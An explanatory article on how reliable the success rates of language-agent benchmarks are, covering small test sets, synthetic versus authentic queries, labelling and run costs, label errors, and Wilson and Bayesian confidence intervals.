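# Small test sets and synthetic queries in the evaluation of language agents

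## What does a score on an agent benchmark estimate?

A language agent is a language model that works on a user's request over several steps by calling tools or operating software. While a plain chatbot answers a question with text and stops, an agent might search a database, use the results to choose its next step, and finish by fixing a bug or booking a train. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a single attempt often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). An attempt can also end in an endless loop or a purchase on the wrong credit card.

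Developers and buyers use benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark is a list of test items, here called queries, with a way to decide whether the agent succeeded at each. The main result is usually the success rate, the share of queries the agent completed correctly. What the success rate estimates depends on where the queries came from and what the reader wants to conclude from it.

The success rate also depends on the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of the state of the work and turns the model's text into actions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that any test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this matters on 22 agent benchmarks, using a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how well a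 ranking would hold up under new conditions of the same kind. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84. The success rate therefore belongs to the pair, and "agent" is best used to mean the pair.

### One test item, taken apart

*ChinaTravel* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a Chinese travel-planning benchmark. In one example request, two people in Nanjing want to spend three days in Hangzhou, and one of them wrote (in Chinese): "We plan to visit West Lake in Hangzhou with a budget of 2000." A short header before the sentence gives the cities, the number of travellers and the number of days.

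To act on that sentence, the agent searches an environment, in this case a database of ten large Chinese cities with 720 flights and 5,770 trains between them, 3,413 attractions, 4,655 restaurants and 4,124 hotels. The search functions imitate those of commercial travel services. The environment also has 25 rules that apply whatever the traveller asked for. For example, the train has to exist, the museum has to be open at the hour of the visit, lunch has to fall between 11:00 and 14:00, and no restaurant may appear twice.

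Someone then has to write the label, which defines success for this particular traveller. For the West Lake request, the label consists of two constraints, each a few lines of code: the attractions in the plan must include the West Lake scenic area, and the total cost must not exceed 2,000 yuan. A program called a checker runs these constraints and the general rules on the finished itinerary. It returns a pass only if the plan satisfies all of them, so an otherwise good itinerary that costs 2,040 yuan fails.

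Even this simple label involves a judgement. The traveller did not say whether the 2,000 yuan was per person or for both, and the code applies it to the combined cost of both people's tickets. If the traveller meant 2,000 each, the checker would reject plans that would have suited them both.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one query. Because language models usually generate text partly at random, two runs of the West Lake query can end differently. The checker should look at the result of the run and ignore the agent's account of it. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a flight-booking agent that announces a successful booking, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also recommends that engineers keep a reference solution for each item, a known answer that passes, to prove that the item is solvable.

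### This list, or requests like these

Shao and colleagues built a planner that pairs the language model DeepSeek-V3 with a search program, and tested it on 154 requests written by people. It passed 57 of them, or 37.0%. This percentage could be an estimate of two different things.

The score could estimate performance on these 154 requests and no others. If the planner always returned the same plan for the same request, the result would be exactly 57 out of 154, with no margin of error, because a second test on the same list would give 57 again. If the plans vary from run to run, the count will vary too, and the evaluator can reduce this variation as much as needed by averaging over more runs. In either case, it doesn't matter that the list might have contained other requests.

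The score could also estimate how well the planner handles travellers' requests of this sort in general, with the 154 queries treated as a sample. In that case, the choice of queries matters even for a perfectly repeatable agent. If the survey had gone out a month later, other people would have answered it, with a few more easy trips or impossible budgets, and the same planner might have passed 50 or 65. An evaluator who wants this broader estimate has to allow for variation from both the choice of queries and the randomness of each run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the two by sorting test data into scenarios, individual tasks and repeated runs of each task.

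Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, the US standards institute, call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They tested 22 language models on tests including GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but there isn't enough evidence that it would do better on similar new questions.

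*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a simple example of the same point. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. B is better on those 100 questions, and no statistics are needed to show it. But if the questions are a sample, and each had an even chance of being one that A gets right, A's score would typically vary by about 5 either way from one set of 100 to the next, so a gap of 2 would be unremarkable.

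Sometimes only the questions on the list matter. Wang mentions a driving-theory test whose questions are public, and famous open problems, where the goal is to solve exactly those problems. A company that reruns its old test cases after every update to check that nothing has broken is also mostly interested in a fixed list. Otherwise, people nearly always want to know how the agent would perform on a wider population of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population", and the usual error bars depend on a similar assumption. This assumption is generous, because benchmark builders rarely have a register of everything users ask from which they could draw at random.

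### Chance error and bias

A score on an agent benchmark estimates the share of all requests of a given kind that the agent can fulfil. If an agent can fulfil half of many thousands of requests, and a benchmark consists of 40 of them drawn at random, the agent will fulfil 20 on average. A result of 17 or 24 would be no surprise, and in about 96 of 100 such draws the number will be from 14 to 26. The difference between the share fulfilled in the benchmark and the share the agent can fulfil overall is chance error.

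The standard error is the typical size of that gap, here about 8 percentage points. A confidence interval is a range around the result, computed from the standard error. Someone who drew 22 red balls out of 40 would report 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 40% to 70%. The "95%" means that if many people each drew 40 balls and computed a range this way, about 95 in 100 of their ranges would contain the true share. For the travel planner's 57 passes out of 154, the same method gives about 29% to 45%.

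Chance error shrinks as the draw grows, though slowly. It takes 160 balls to halve the standard error of 40.

Now suppose that whoever filled the urn left out many of the blue balls because they were awkward to handle. Whether we draw 40 balls or 40,000, we are estimating the share of red in this urn, which is higher than the share among all the balls that should have gone in. The difference between those two shares is bias. For a benchmark, bias is the difference between the success rate on the kind of queries it contains and the success rate on the requests that users will bring. Adding more queries of the same kind does not change the bias, but it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

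In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched samples of tasks from 43 agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks in total, to US occupations. The tasks clustered heavily in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both is digital. They attribute the clustering to benchmark builders favouring tasks that are easy to state and check. Employment isn't quite the right comparison, because people may bring agents more programming than the labour market would suggest. Still, an average over all those tasks would have a tiny standard error and would describe a mixture of work that nobody had matched to demand.

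*SQBench* (2026), a benchmark of 220 workplace tasks, describes its tasks as abstractions of work patterns and disclaims any statistical representativeness. It limits its main workplace results to performance within the task set, rather than estimating performance on the wider population of workplace tasks. Because each agent attempted each task only once, even the score for this fixed set includes an unknown amount of luck.

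A confidence interval for generalized accuracy, as Keller and colleagues define it, covers only performance on test items similar to those on the benchmark. It does not establish whether users' requests are similar to those items. Hardy and colleagues make the same reservation about their own method, noting that a result that carries over to new benchmark-like tasks does not establish that the benchmark represents real use. They also found that, with the few scaffolds that the leaderboards covered, even infinitely many more tasks of the same construction would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

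### Authentic and synthetic queries

An authentic query states a requirement that a real person had, in that person's words or close to them. The West Lake request is an example. A synthetic query is one that a language model wrote, or that someone produced by filling in a template, whether or not a person checked it afterwards. ChinaTravel contains both kinds. For the synthetic queries, a script randomly picks the cities, the number of days, the size of the party and some constraints, and a language model turns them into a request from an imaginary traveller, such as someone in Hangzhou who wants to spend two days in Shanghai and try the local dishes.

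Some queries fall between synthetic queries and real requests. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for professional work, distinguishes tasks that experts design from tasks that researchers convert from real requests. Experts write the whole task themselves and specify its requirements most precisely, but it may be work that nobody needed done.

Authentic queries can be biased as well. Student volunteers wrote the 154 ChinaTravel requests. Their instructions listed the kinds of constraint that the agent could handle, and Shao and colleagues discarded requests that they could not verify in the database, so the sample represents only students' trips that fit the checker. The students did include wishes that the query-generating script had no slot for, such as a limit on the cost of meals or a fixed departure time.

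A language model can write the request, write the label or grade the finished run, and the phrase "synthetic data" tends to blur these roles. For ChinaTravel's human-written requests, GPT-4o drafted the constraint code that serves as the label, then five annotators corrected it and three developers reviewed it twice. For the synthetic requests, the constraints come first and a language model writes a sentence to fit them. In SQBench, a language model does some of the grading on 107 of the 220 tasks.

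Query writing and grading can each introduce errors independently of the other. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) could separate the two for search engines because its test collection had 51 human queries and 31 model-written ones, with relevance grades from both human experts and GPT-4. GPT-4's grades were about 0.28 points higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 3. Such leniency would inflate scores even if every query were authentic, and flawless human grading can't correct for queries that no user would ask. Whether a query is synthetic therefore depends on who or what wrote it, and evaluations need to state separately where its label and grade came from.

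The builder of an agent benchmark has to choose between a few dozen authentic queries and thousands of synthetic ones. Authentic queries stay fairly close to what users want, but people have to collect and label each one, and a score based on so few has a large chance error. Using thousands of synthetic queries nearly eliminates that error but introduces a bias whose size is unknown until someone runs the same agents on real requests.

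## Why do agent benchmarks contain so few hand-labelled queries?

Most benchmarks for language agents have between 50 and 500 queries, while MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, has about 15,000 questions. Agent benchmarks stay small because people need hours to write, label and check each query, and because evaluators pay for every attempt each agent makes at it.

### The size of benchmarks in use

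Agent benchmarks cover quite different kinds of work. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a set of command-line jobs, such as compiling code or configuring a system. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, which must follow a company's rules while a language model plays a customer who wants to return a purchase or change a flight. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains questions with short factual answers that an assistant can find only by searching the web, reading files or calculating. SWE-bench Verified contains real problem reports from software projects, and *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) draws on it for a larger test of general agents.

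*AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compiles figures on two more benchmarks: OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, and TheAgentCompany, where they do a firm's programming, personnel and administrative work. Three of the benchmarks in the table appeared in 2026. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets errands on the live web, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) has agents search thousands of papers for what biologists know about a fruit-fly gene. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains command-line tasks rebuilt from recordings people had made of their own work.

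| Benchmark | Queries | Who wrote them | Who labelled them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverydayBench | 77 | people, for the benchmark | at least three curators per query | Huang and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | people, for the benchmark | people, with test programs and a reference solution | *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* |
| FlyAOC | 100 | a filter that selected genes from a database | the database's expert curators | Zhang and colleagues |
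| ChinaTravel, human part | 154 | student volunteers | GPT-4o, then annotators and developers | Shao and colleagues |
| τ-bench | 165 (retail 115, airline 50) | the researchers | the researchers | Yao and colleagues |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | people, for the benchmark | people, for the benchmark | Xie and colleagues |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | 200 | a program, from recordings | the program, with manual review | Chu and colleagues |
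| OSWorld | 412 | nine computer science students | the same students | Xie and colleagues |
| GAIA | 466 | the researchers and paid annotators | each question's writer and two more annotators | Mialon and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | people reporting software problems | test programs do the scoring | Li and colleagues |

Hand-labelled queries are not always authentic. Of these ten benchmarks, only ChinaTravel and SWE-bench Verified consist of authentic queries, though TerminalWorld's are based on things people did. Mialon and colleagues concede that some GAIA questions sound unnatural, because they contain more detail than a real user would give, to ensure that only one answer is correct.

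Larger sets exist, mostly where a simulated environment makes checking easy. *ShellBench* (2026) lists 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone (Gaia2), 750 tasks in nine simulated apps (AppWorld) and 690 workplace requests checked against five databases (WorkBench). Sets that use live websites or a realistic personal desktop are smaller, with 153 tasks in ClawBench and 184 in MyPCBench. In TerminalWorld, the bottleneck was human review. Chu and colleagues' software turned 80,870 recordings into 1,530 tasks without human help, but people reviewed only 200 of them, and the team compared eight leading models on those 200.

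Evaluators often use far fewer queries than a benchmark contains. Li and colleagues sampled 50 of the 500 queries in SWE-bench Verified, 50 of the 278 in τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench) and 124 of the 1,266 in BrowseComp, a web-search test. Across seven benchmarks, they kept 496 of 3,623 queries. They ran ten models three times on each query, for a total of 14,880 runs; the full sets would have required 108,690. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) includes a test on 27 GAIA questions. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 tasks for developing an agent and 53 for testing it, so that the agent's designers can't tune it to the test.

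Scores for a single domain rest on even fewer tasks. The τ-trait benchmark, which *CAST* (2026) uses to test agents with more varied simulated customers, has 218 tasks, but only 20 concern telehealth and 18 telecoms, so each telecoms task counts for 5.6 percentage points of the telecoms score. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can judge other agents' work, using 155 tasks in seven groups of 9 to 52. EverydayBench's 77 queries fall into five types, averaging about 15 each, and Huang and colleagues name a different leading agent for nearly every type.

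### From a request to a usable query

The first step is to get a request from somebody. ChinaTravel collected requests through a survey, and Chu and colleagues took theirs from existing recordings. For GAIA, the researchers wrote some questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators, who wrote new ones from sources unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia or published papers.

Most raw material for agent benchmarks is unusable. TerminalWorld's 1,530 tasks amount to 1.9% of the recordings it started with. Zhang and colleagues began with a database of about 17,000 fruit-fly genes and kept the 3,999 that had an expert-written summary. Of those, 3,446 had at least ten full papers that an agent could read, and 314 had enough recoverable evidence to score two of the three tasks. The benchmark contains the top 100. Shi and colleagues excluded shopping and travel searches because prices and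 ratings change too quickly, and desktop tasks in which a pop-up window might interfere. Such exclusions make scoring more reliable but can add bias, because users ask about prices and run into pop-ups.

Someone then has to turn what the person wants into conditions that a program or a judge can check. Yao and colleagues specified each customer's wishes so fully that only one outcome is correct. In one of their tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop's rules allow only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The label consists of one change to the shop's database (the return of the bottle) and two figures that must appear in the agent's messages (54.04 and 41.64). Without the sentence about saving money, the simulated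 customer might choose the return in one run and the exchange in the next, and one of these two correct results would not match the label.

Many everyday requests have no single right outcome. For these, Huang and colleagues wrote conditions that any acceptable result must meet. At least three curators worked on each query and had to agree at every step. They started with what the request states and added what the person would reasonably expect, such as advice on preparing for cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. They then decided whether a program could check each condition, whether it needed a comparison with the web pages the agent cites, or whether it called for judgement. For conditions that called for judgement, they described poor, middling and full results. Each query had 7.6 conditions on average, and the whole set had nearly 600. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), another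 benchmark of everyday tasks, has a similar number per task, with 767 scoring points for 104 tasks.

The builders also need to know that the query can be solved. Each Terminal-Bench task comes with a working solution. Yao and colleagues wrote a first version of each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript, removed any ambiguity they noticed and repeated these steps. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected all those the agent rarely or never solved, since consistent failure may mean the task is impossible. A successful run leaves a record of the correct actions, so they could copy and edit that record to make the label instead of writing it from scratch.

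Finally, other people try the query. Two new annotators independently answered each GAIA question, and it passed if both reached the original answer. Only 68% of the questions were good as first written, and the researchers corrected or removed the rest. A typical faulty question depended on a web page without specifying which version. Writers rarely notice such ambiguity in their own questions, so this check is hard to skip.

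Few papers state how long this takes. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each GAIA question took two hours of annotator time, including validation and repairs, or about 930 hours for the whole benchmark. Xie and colleagues estimated the labour behind three other benchmarks to compare it with their own automatic method. They assumed pay from $2 an hour, as in some low-income countries, to $25 an hour for graduate students. The following table applies the same rates to GAIA.

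| Benchmark | Hours per query | Cost per query | Basis for the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 2 | $4–50 | estimate by Mialon and colleagues |
| τ-bench | 2 | $4–50 | guess by Xie and colleagues: 40 trial runs, three minutes to inspect each |
| OSWorld | 4.4 | $8.80–110 | 1,800 hours for 412 queries |
| TheAgentCompany | 17 | $34–425 | 3,000 hours for 175 queries |

These figures are rough. The one for τ-bench leaves out the design of the databases and tools, so Xie and colleagues call it a lower bound. The pay range assumes that students or general annotators can do the work, but Yao and colleagues suggest medicine, tax and law as domains for later benchmarks, and a doctor or tax lawyer costs a lot more than $25 an hour. Even so, the hours alone explain a good deal of why benchmarks contain so few hand-labelled queries. At TheAgentCompany's pace, one person would need more than eight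 years of full-time work to build a benchmark of 1,000 queries.

Labels may also need maintenance. Huang and colleagues scored one fixed set of finished runs three times against the live web. The average score was 69.0% at first, 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. Prices and availability had changed, so pages that once supported a claim no longer did. Huang and colleagues consider the drop correct, since an outdated recommendation is less useful. But when the label is a fixed answer, as in GAIA, a changed page can make the label wrong. Mialon and colleagues expected that someone would have to remove broken questions and add new ones from year to year.

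### The price of a run

Labelling a query is a one-off cost, but running agents on it costs money every time. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per run. Taking one agent through ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, compared with over $450 for Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

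*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down costs from the same leaderboard by query. On the leaderboard's 50-query version of SWE-bench Verified, the median agent cost $3.26 per query, the cheapest $0.08 and the most expensive $32. At those prices, running all 500 queries once would cost $1,630 for the median agent and $16,000 for the most expensive. Five attempts at each query, the practice on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, would raise the most expensive agent's bill to $80,000. These costs help explain why the leaderboard uses 50 queries and, in most cases, one attempt at each.

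A GAIA question costs about $50 to make at the higher rate of pay, and running the median agent on it costs $0.85. After about 60 runs, evaluators have spent more on runs than the question cost to make. With the most expensive agent in Ndzomga's data, at $17.14 per question, this takes three runs.

Generating queries automatically removes only the first cost. Xie and colleagues' software produced over 6,000 tasks, yet they tested each model on only 50 tasks from each of six difficulty levels and measured human performance on 20. Shi and colleagues tried 13 models as judges that only read a record of an agent's work, but their budget allowed for just two models when the judges could also use tools to check the results.

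Mistakes add to the cost. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had already paid for when they found that a scaffold distributed with τ-bench included actual benchmark tasks among the examples it showed the model. Evaluation also takes time. Running a benchmark one query at a time could take weeks before they spread the work over hundreds of virtual machines.

Falling prices may not solve the problem. The price of OpenAI's o3 model fell by 80% between its release and the leaderboard's publication, but Kapoor and colleagues found that more accurate agents tended to use more tokens on six of the nine benchmarks. Builders have also moved on to longer tasks. EverydayBench, from November 2026, is both the newest and the smallest benchmark in the first table. Huang and colleagues tested 23 combinations of agent and model on it, with one complete run per query.

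### What one wrong label does

A wrong label can cause good work to be marked as a failure or bad work as a pass. One wrong label can move an agent's score by 2.5 percentage points in a set of 40 queries, compared with 0.2 points in a set of 500.

If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected damage is the same in small and large test sets, but the share of wrong labels depends much more on luck in a small set. A set of 40 queries will contain two errors on average, but about one time in eight it will contain none, and about one time in twenty it will contain five or more. In a set of 500, the share of wrong labels will usually lie between 3% and 7%.

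Benchmark errors matter most for strong agents. Suppose one query in 40 is impossible and an agent completes 38 of the other 39. Its score is 95%, and one of its two apparent failures is due to the benchmark. An impossible query does little harm to a comparison between agents, because it lowers every agent's score equally. A label that rejects one of several valid solutions is worse, because it lowers the scores of only the agents that chose that solution. On EverydayBench the two best configurations each passed 42 of the 77 queries, so a single label of this kind could have put one ahead of the other.

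The usual defence of small sets is that people can check them thoroughly. Yao and colleagues say they traded quantity for quality, and Mialon and colleagues make the same argument for GAIA. Careful checking helps, but it can miss errors. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier audit found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, even though its builders had run each retail task more than 40 times. A corrected edition, τ-bench Verified, followed. Even two dozen faulty tasks would be 9% of the 278 in τ²-bench, and a larger share of the 165 in the original. Agents that did poorly on the uncorrected version may have been better than their scores suggested.

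OSWorld's scoring scripts compare the file an agent produces with a reference file. Shi and colleagues warn that these scripts can misjudge a run because they don't cover every detail and unusual case. The team inspected each run by hand before relying on the result. Kapoor and colleagues examined failed runs on three benchmarks and found that in roughly 40% of them the agent had hit an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Some of those runs would probably have failed anyway, but all such failures lower the agent's score.

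Conditions that call for judgement may have no single correct verdict. Huang and colleagues asked two people to grade 72 parts of finished results using the same written descriptions. The annotators' agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The language model that does the official grading agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.63). These figures are a reasonable argument for using the model, but they also show that more human effort would not have produced unambiguous labels.

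### How often papers report uncertainty

Most papers that introduce benchmarks don't say how far a score might be off, which matters more when there are few queries. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, drawn from six leading conferences up to 2024. Twenty-nine specialists read the papers and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results. The exact figure is uncertain because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately across the questions, but the true share is unlikely to be a majority.

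The review also found that 17.1% of the benchmarks chose their test items at least partly by random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of items from easily available datasets. Most of the benchmarks therefore did not meet the assumption behind the usual error bars, which is that items are drawn at random.

Most of those 445 benchmarks test plain language models. There is less evidence about agents, but it points the same way. Zhang and colleagues observe that the papers behind SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld, five of the best-known agent benchmarks, report scores without confidence intervals, and they connect this with the cost of runs. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a small audit, scored eight agent papers and four older papers on non-agent benchmarks from 0 to 1 on how fully each describes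 its evaluation. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models or fully identified the software environment in which the agents worked. The audit did not score error bars, but without such details it is hard for others to repeat a test and see how much the result changes.

Cost only partly excuses leaving out error bars. Measuring run-to-run variation requires paying for more attempts, but a single pass is enough to estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of queries. Zhang and colleagues did this for FlyAOC by repeatedly resampling their 100 genes and recalculating the score, without additional runs.

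## How uncertain is a success rate measured on a few dozen queries?

Suppose an agent attempts 40 queries once each and completes 28 of them. Its success rate is 70%, and the usual calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 84%. An agent at the bottom of that range fails nearly three times as often as one at the top. The interval covers only chance error, so any bias in the choice of queries would add to the uncertainty.

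### The standard error of a success rate

Let p be the share of all requests of this kind that the agent would complete. Score each query 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The score of a randomly drawn query is 1 with probability p, so its average is p. It lies 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore

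p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the queries are independent draws, their variances add up, and the number of passes in n queries has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the number of passes by n gives the success rate and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators don't know the true success rate p, so they use the measured rate instead. For 28 passes in 40, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/40) = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Here that is 14.2 points each way, so the interval runs from 55.8% to 84.2%.

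With one run per query, the formula covers chance variation in both the agent's behaviour and the choice of queries, since both affect whether a query ends in a pass. Separating the two takes repeated runs, which a later section covers. The standard error is largest when the agent passes half the queries. With 40 queries, it is 7.9 percentage points at a success rate of 50% and 4.7 at 90%.

The table shows how the interval narrows for an agent that passes 70% of its queries. The last column uses a better formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson, explained below.

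| Queries | Passes | Standard error (points) | Usual 95% interval | Width (points) | Wilson's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 10.2 | 49.9–90.1% | 40.2 | 48.1–85.5% |
| 40 | 28 | 7.2 | 55.8–84.2% | 28.4 | 54.6–81.9% |
| 100 | 70 | 4.6 | 61.0–79.0% | 18.0 | 60.4–78.1% |
| 500 | 350 | 2.0 | 66.0–74.0% | 8.0 | 65.8–73.9% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 1.4 | 67.2–72.8% | 5.7 | 67.1–72.8% |

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many queries. Going from 40 queries to 160 reduces the margin from 14 points each way to 7. A margin of 5 points takes 323 queries, and a margin of 3 points takes 897. Xie and colleagues estimated 17 hours per query for TheAgentCompany. At that rate, adding 120 queries to a set of 40 would take 2,040 hours, or about a year of one person's work.

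For an agent that completes 9 of the 18 telecoms tasks in the τ-trait benchmark, Wilson's interval runs from 29% to 71%.

### Queries that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the queries are independent draws. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this assumption on results from 129 agents that had attempted all 500 queries in SWE-bench Verified. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 of the queries and computed each agent's score and the usual 95% interval. When the draws were random, the scores typically had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, in line with the formula, and the intervals contained the agent's score on all 500 queries 95% of the time.

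The 500 queries come from 12 software projects. When Qiu took 20 queries from each of two projects, the standard deviation rose to 9.0 points, so those 40 queries gave about as precise an estimate as 26 random ones. When all 40 came from a single project, the intervals contained the full score only 83% of the time. An agent that solves one problem in a project is somewhat more likely to solve another, so a second query from the same project adds less information than one from a different project.

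The effect can be much stronger when queries come from templates. In a test of a small mathematics model, Qiu found a standard deviation of 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, compared with 9.2 points for 100 problems from 10 templates.

The standard remedy is a clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for questions that come in groups. It accounts for how much scores within a group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. But the method needs many groups, so it fails if all 40 queries come from one project, because the test then contains no evidence of how much projects differ. A related method, which repeatedly redraws whole projects from the test set, produced intervals that contained the full score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Qiu used other agents'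 public results to estimate how much projects differ, and intervals widened accordingly contained the full score 94–95% of the time.

### Where the usual formula breaks down

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows, whatever the individual scores look like. With few queries the curve may fit poorly, particularly when p is near 0 or 1, because the possible averages bunch up against that limit. The formula also calculates the margin of error from the measured rate, so a lucky test gives a rate that is too high and, if that rate is near 1, an interval that is too narrow.

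With 40 queries, the usual 95% interval contains the agent's true success rate in 93% of tests if that rate is 70%, but in only 87% if it is 95%. These figures come from adding up the exact probabilities. An agent with a true rate of 95% completes all 40 queries in about 13% of tests. The measured rate is then 100%, the standard error is √(1 × 0/40) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If the agent completes 38 of the 40, the interval runs from 88% to an impossible 102%.

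Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals miss the true success rate. They used simulated tests because a real agent's true rate is unknown. They drew 100 true rates, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 tests, and they repeated the procedure five times. They computed intervals for every test by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate.

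With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals missed the true rate in 7.5% of tests instead of 5%, and they missed more often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from the kind of resampling Zhang and colleagues used for FlyAOC, also missed too often. Resampling can't help when every result is a pass, because every resampled set will also contain only passes.

The simulation overstates the problem for an agent of middling ability. It treats all true rates as equally likely, which makes every possible number of passes equally likely too. On a 10-question test, the simulated model therefore gets all or none of the questions right in 2 cases out of 11, and the usual interval shrinks to a point each time. In Qiu's data, every agent had a success rate between 10% and 90%, which partly explains why the usual interval did so well there. Drawing 40 queries from a pool of only 500 also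 makes scores vary slightly less than the formula predicts. But extreme scores do occur in practice, and Bowyer and colleagues show real results on a 20-question test of tool use where the usual intervals shrink to a point or extend past 100%.

Miller recommends using the central limit theorem to compute standard errors, and considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The theorem requires scores with finite variance, which pass-or-fail scores always have, and a large number of questions. Miller doesn't say how many are enough in that passage, but two of the three tests in his worked example have 2,500 and 5,000 questions. The third has 164, and at its score of about 84%, the usual normal-approximation interval and the Wilson interval differ by less than a percentage point at either end.

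The disagreement is therefore narrower than the later paper's title suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula where its assumptions hold, but decline to name a test size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the case. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute, work as well in large tests and work much better in small ones. This is convincing for a single success rate, and an evaluator with 40 queries has no good reason to use the usual formula.

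### Two better intervals

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. Wilson's interval contains every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from that true rate rather than from the measured one.

Take the ends of the usual interval for 28 passes in 40. If the true rate were 84%, the standard error would be 5.8 points, and a score of 70% would lie 2.4 standard errors below it. That is too far, so Wilson's interval excludes 84%. If the true rate were 56%, the standard error would be 7.8 points and the score would be only 1.8 standard errors above it, so 56% stays in. Solving for the two rates at exactly 1.96 standard errors gives

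(m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where m is the measured rate, n the number of queries and z = 1.96. For the example, the result is 54.6% to 81.9%. The centre of the interval is 68.2%, a little closer to 50% than the score, as if the agent had attempted about four more queries and passed half of them. The interval never extends below 0% or above 100%. For 40 passes in 40, it runs from 91.2% to 100%.

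The Bayesian method starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then after s passes in n queries the true rate follows a known distribution,

Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s)

and the 95% interval runs from the point with 2.5% of the distribution below it to the point with 2.5% above it. For 28 passes in 40, the distribution is Beta(29, 13) and the interval is 54.5% to 81.9%, nearly identical to Wilson's. The interpretation differs, however. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this particular interval, which is what many readers wrongly take an ordinary confidence interval to mean.

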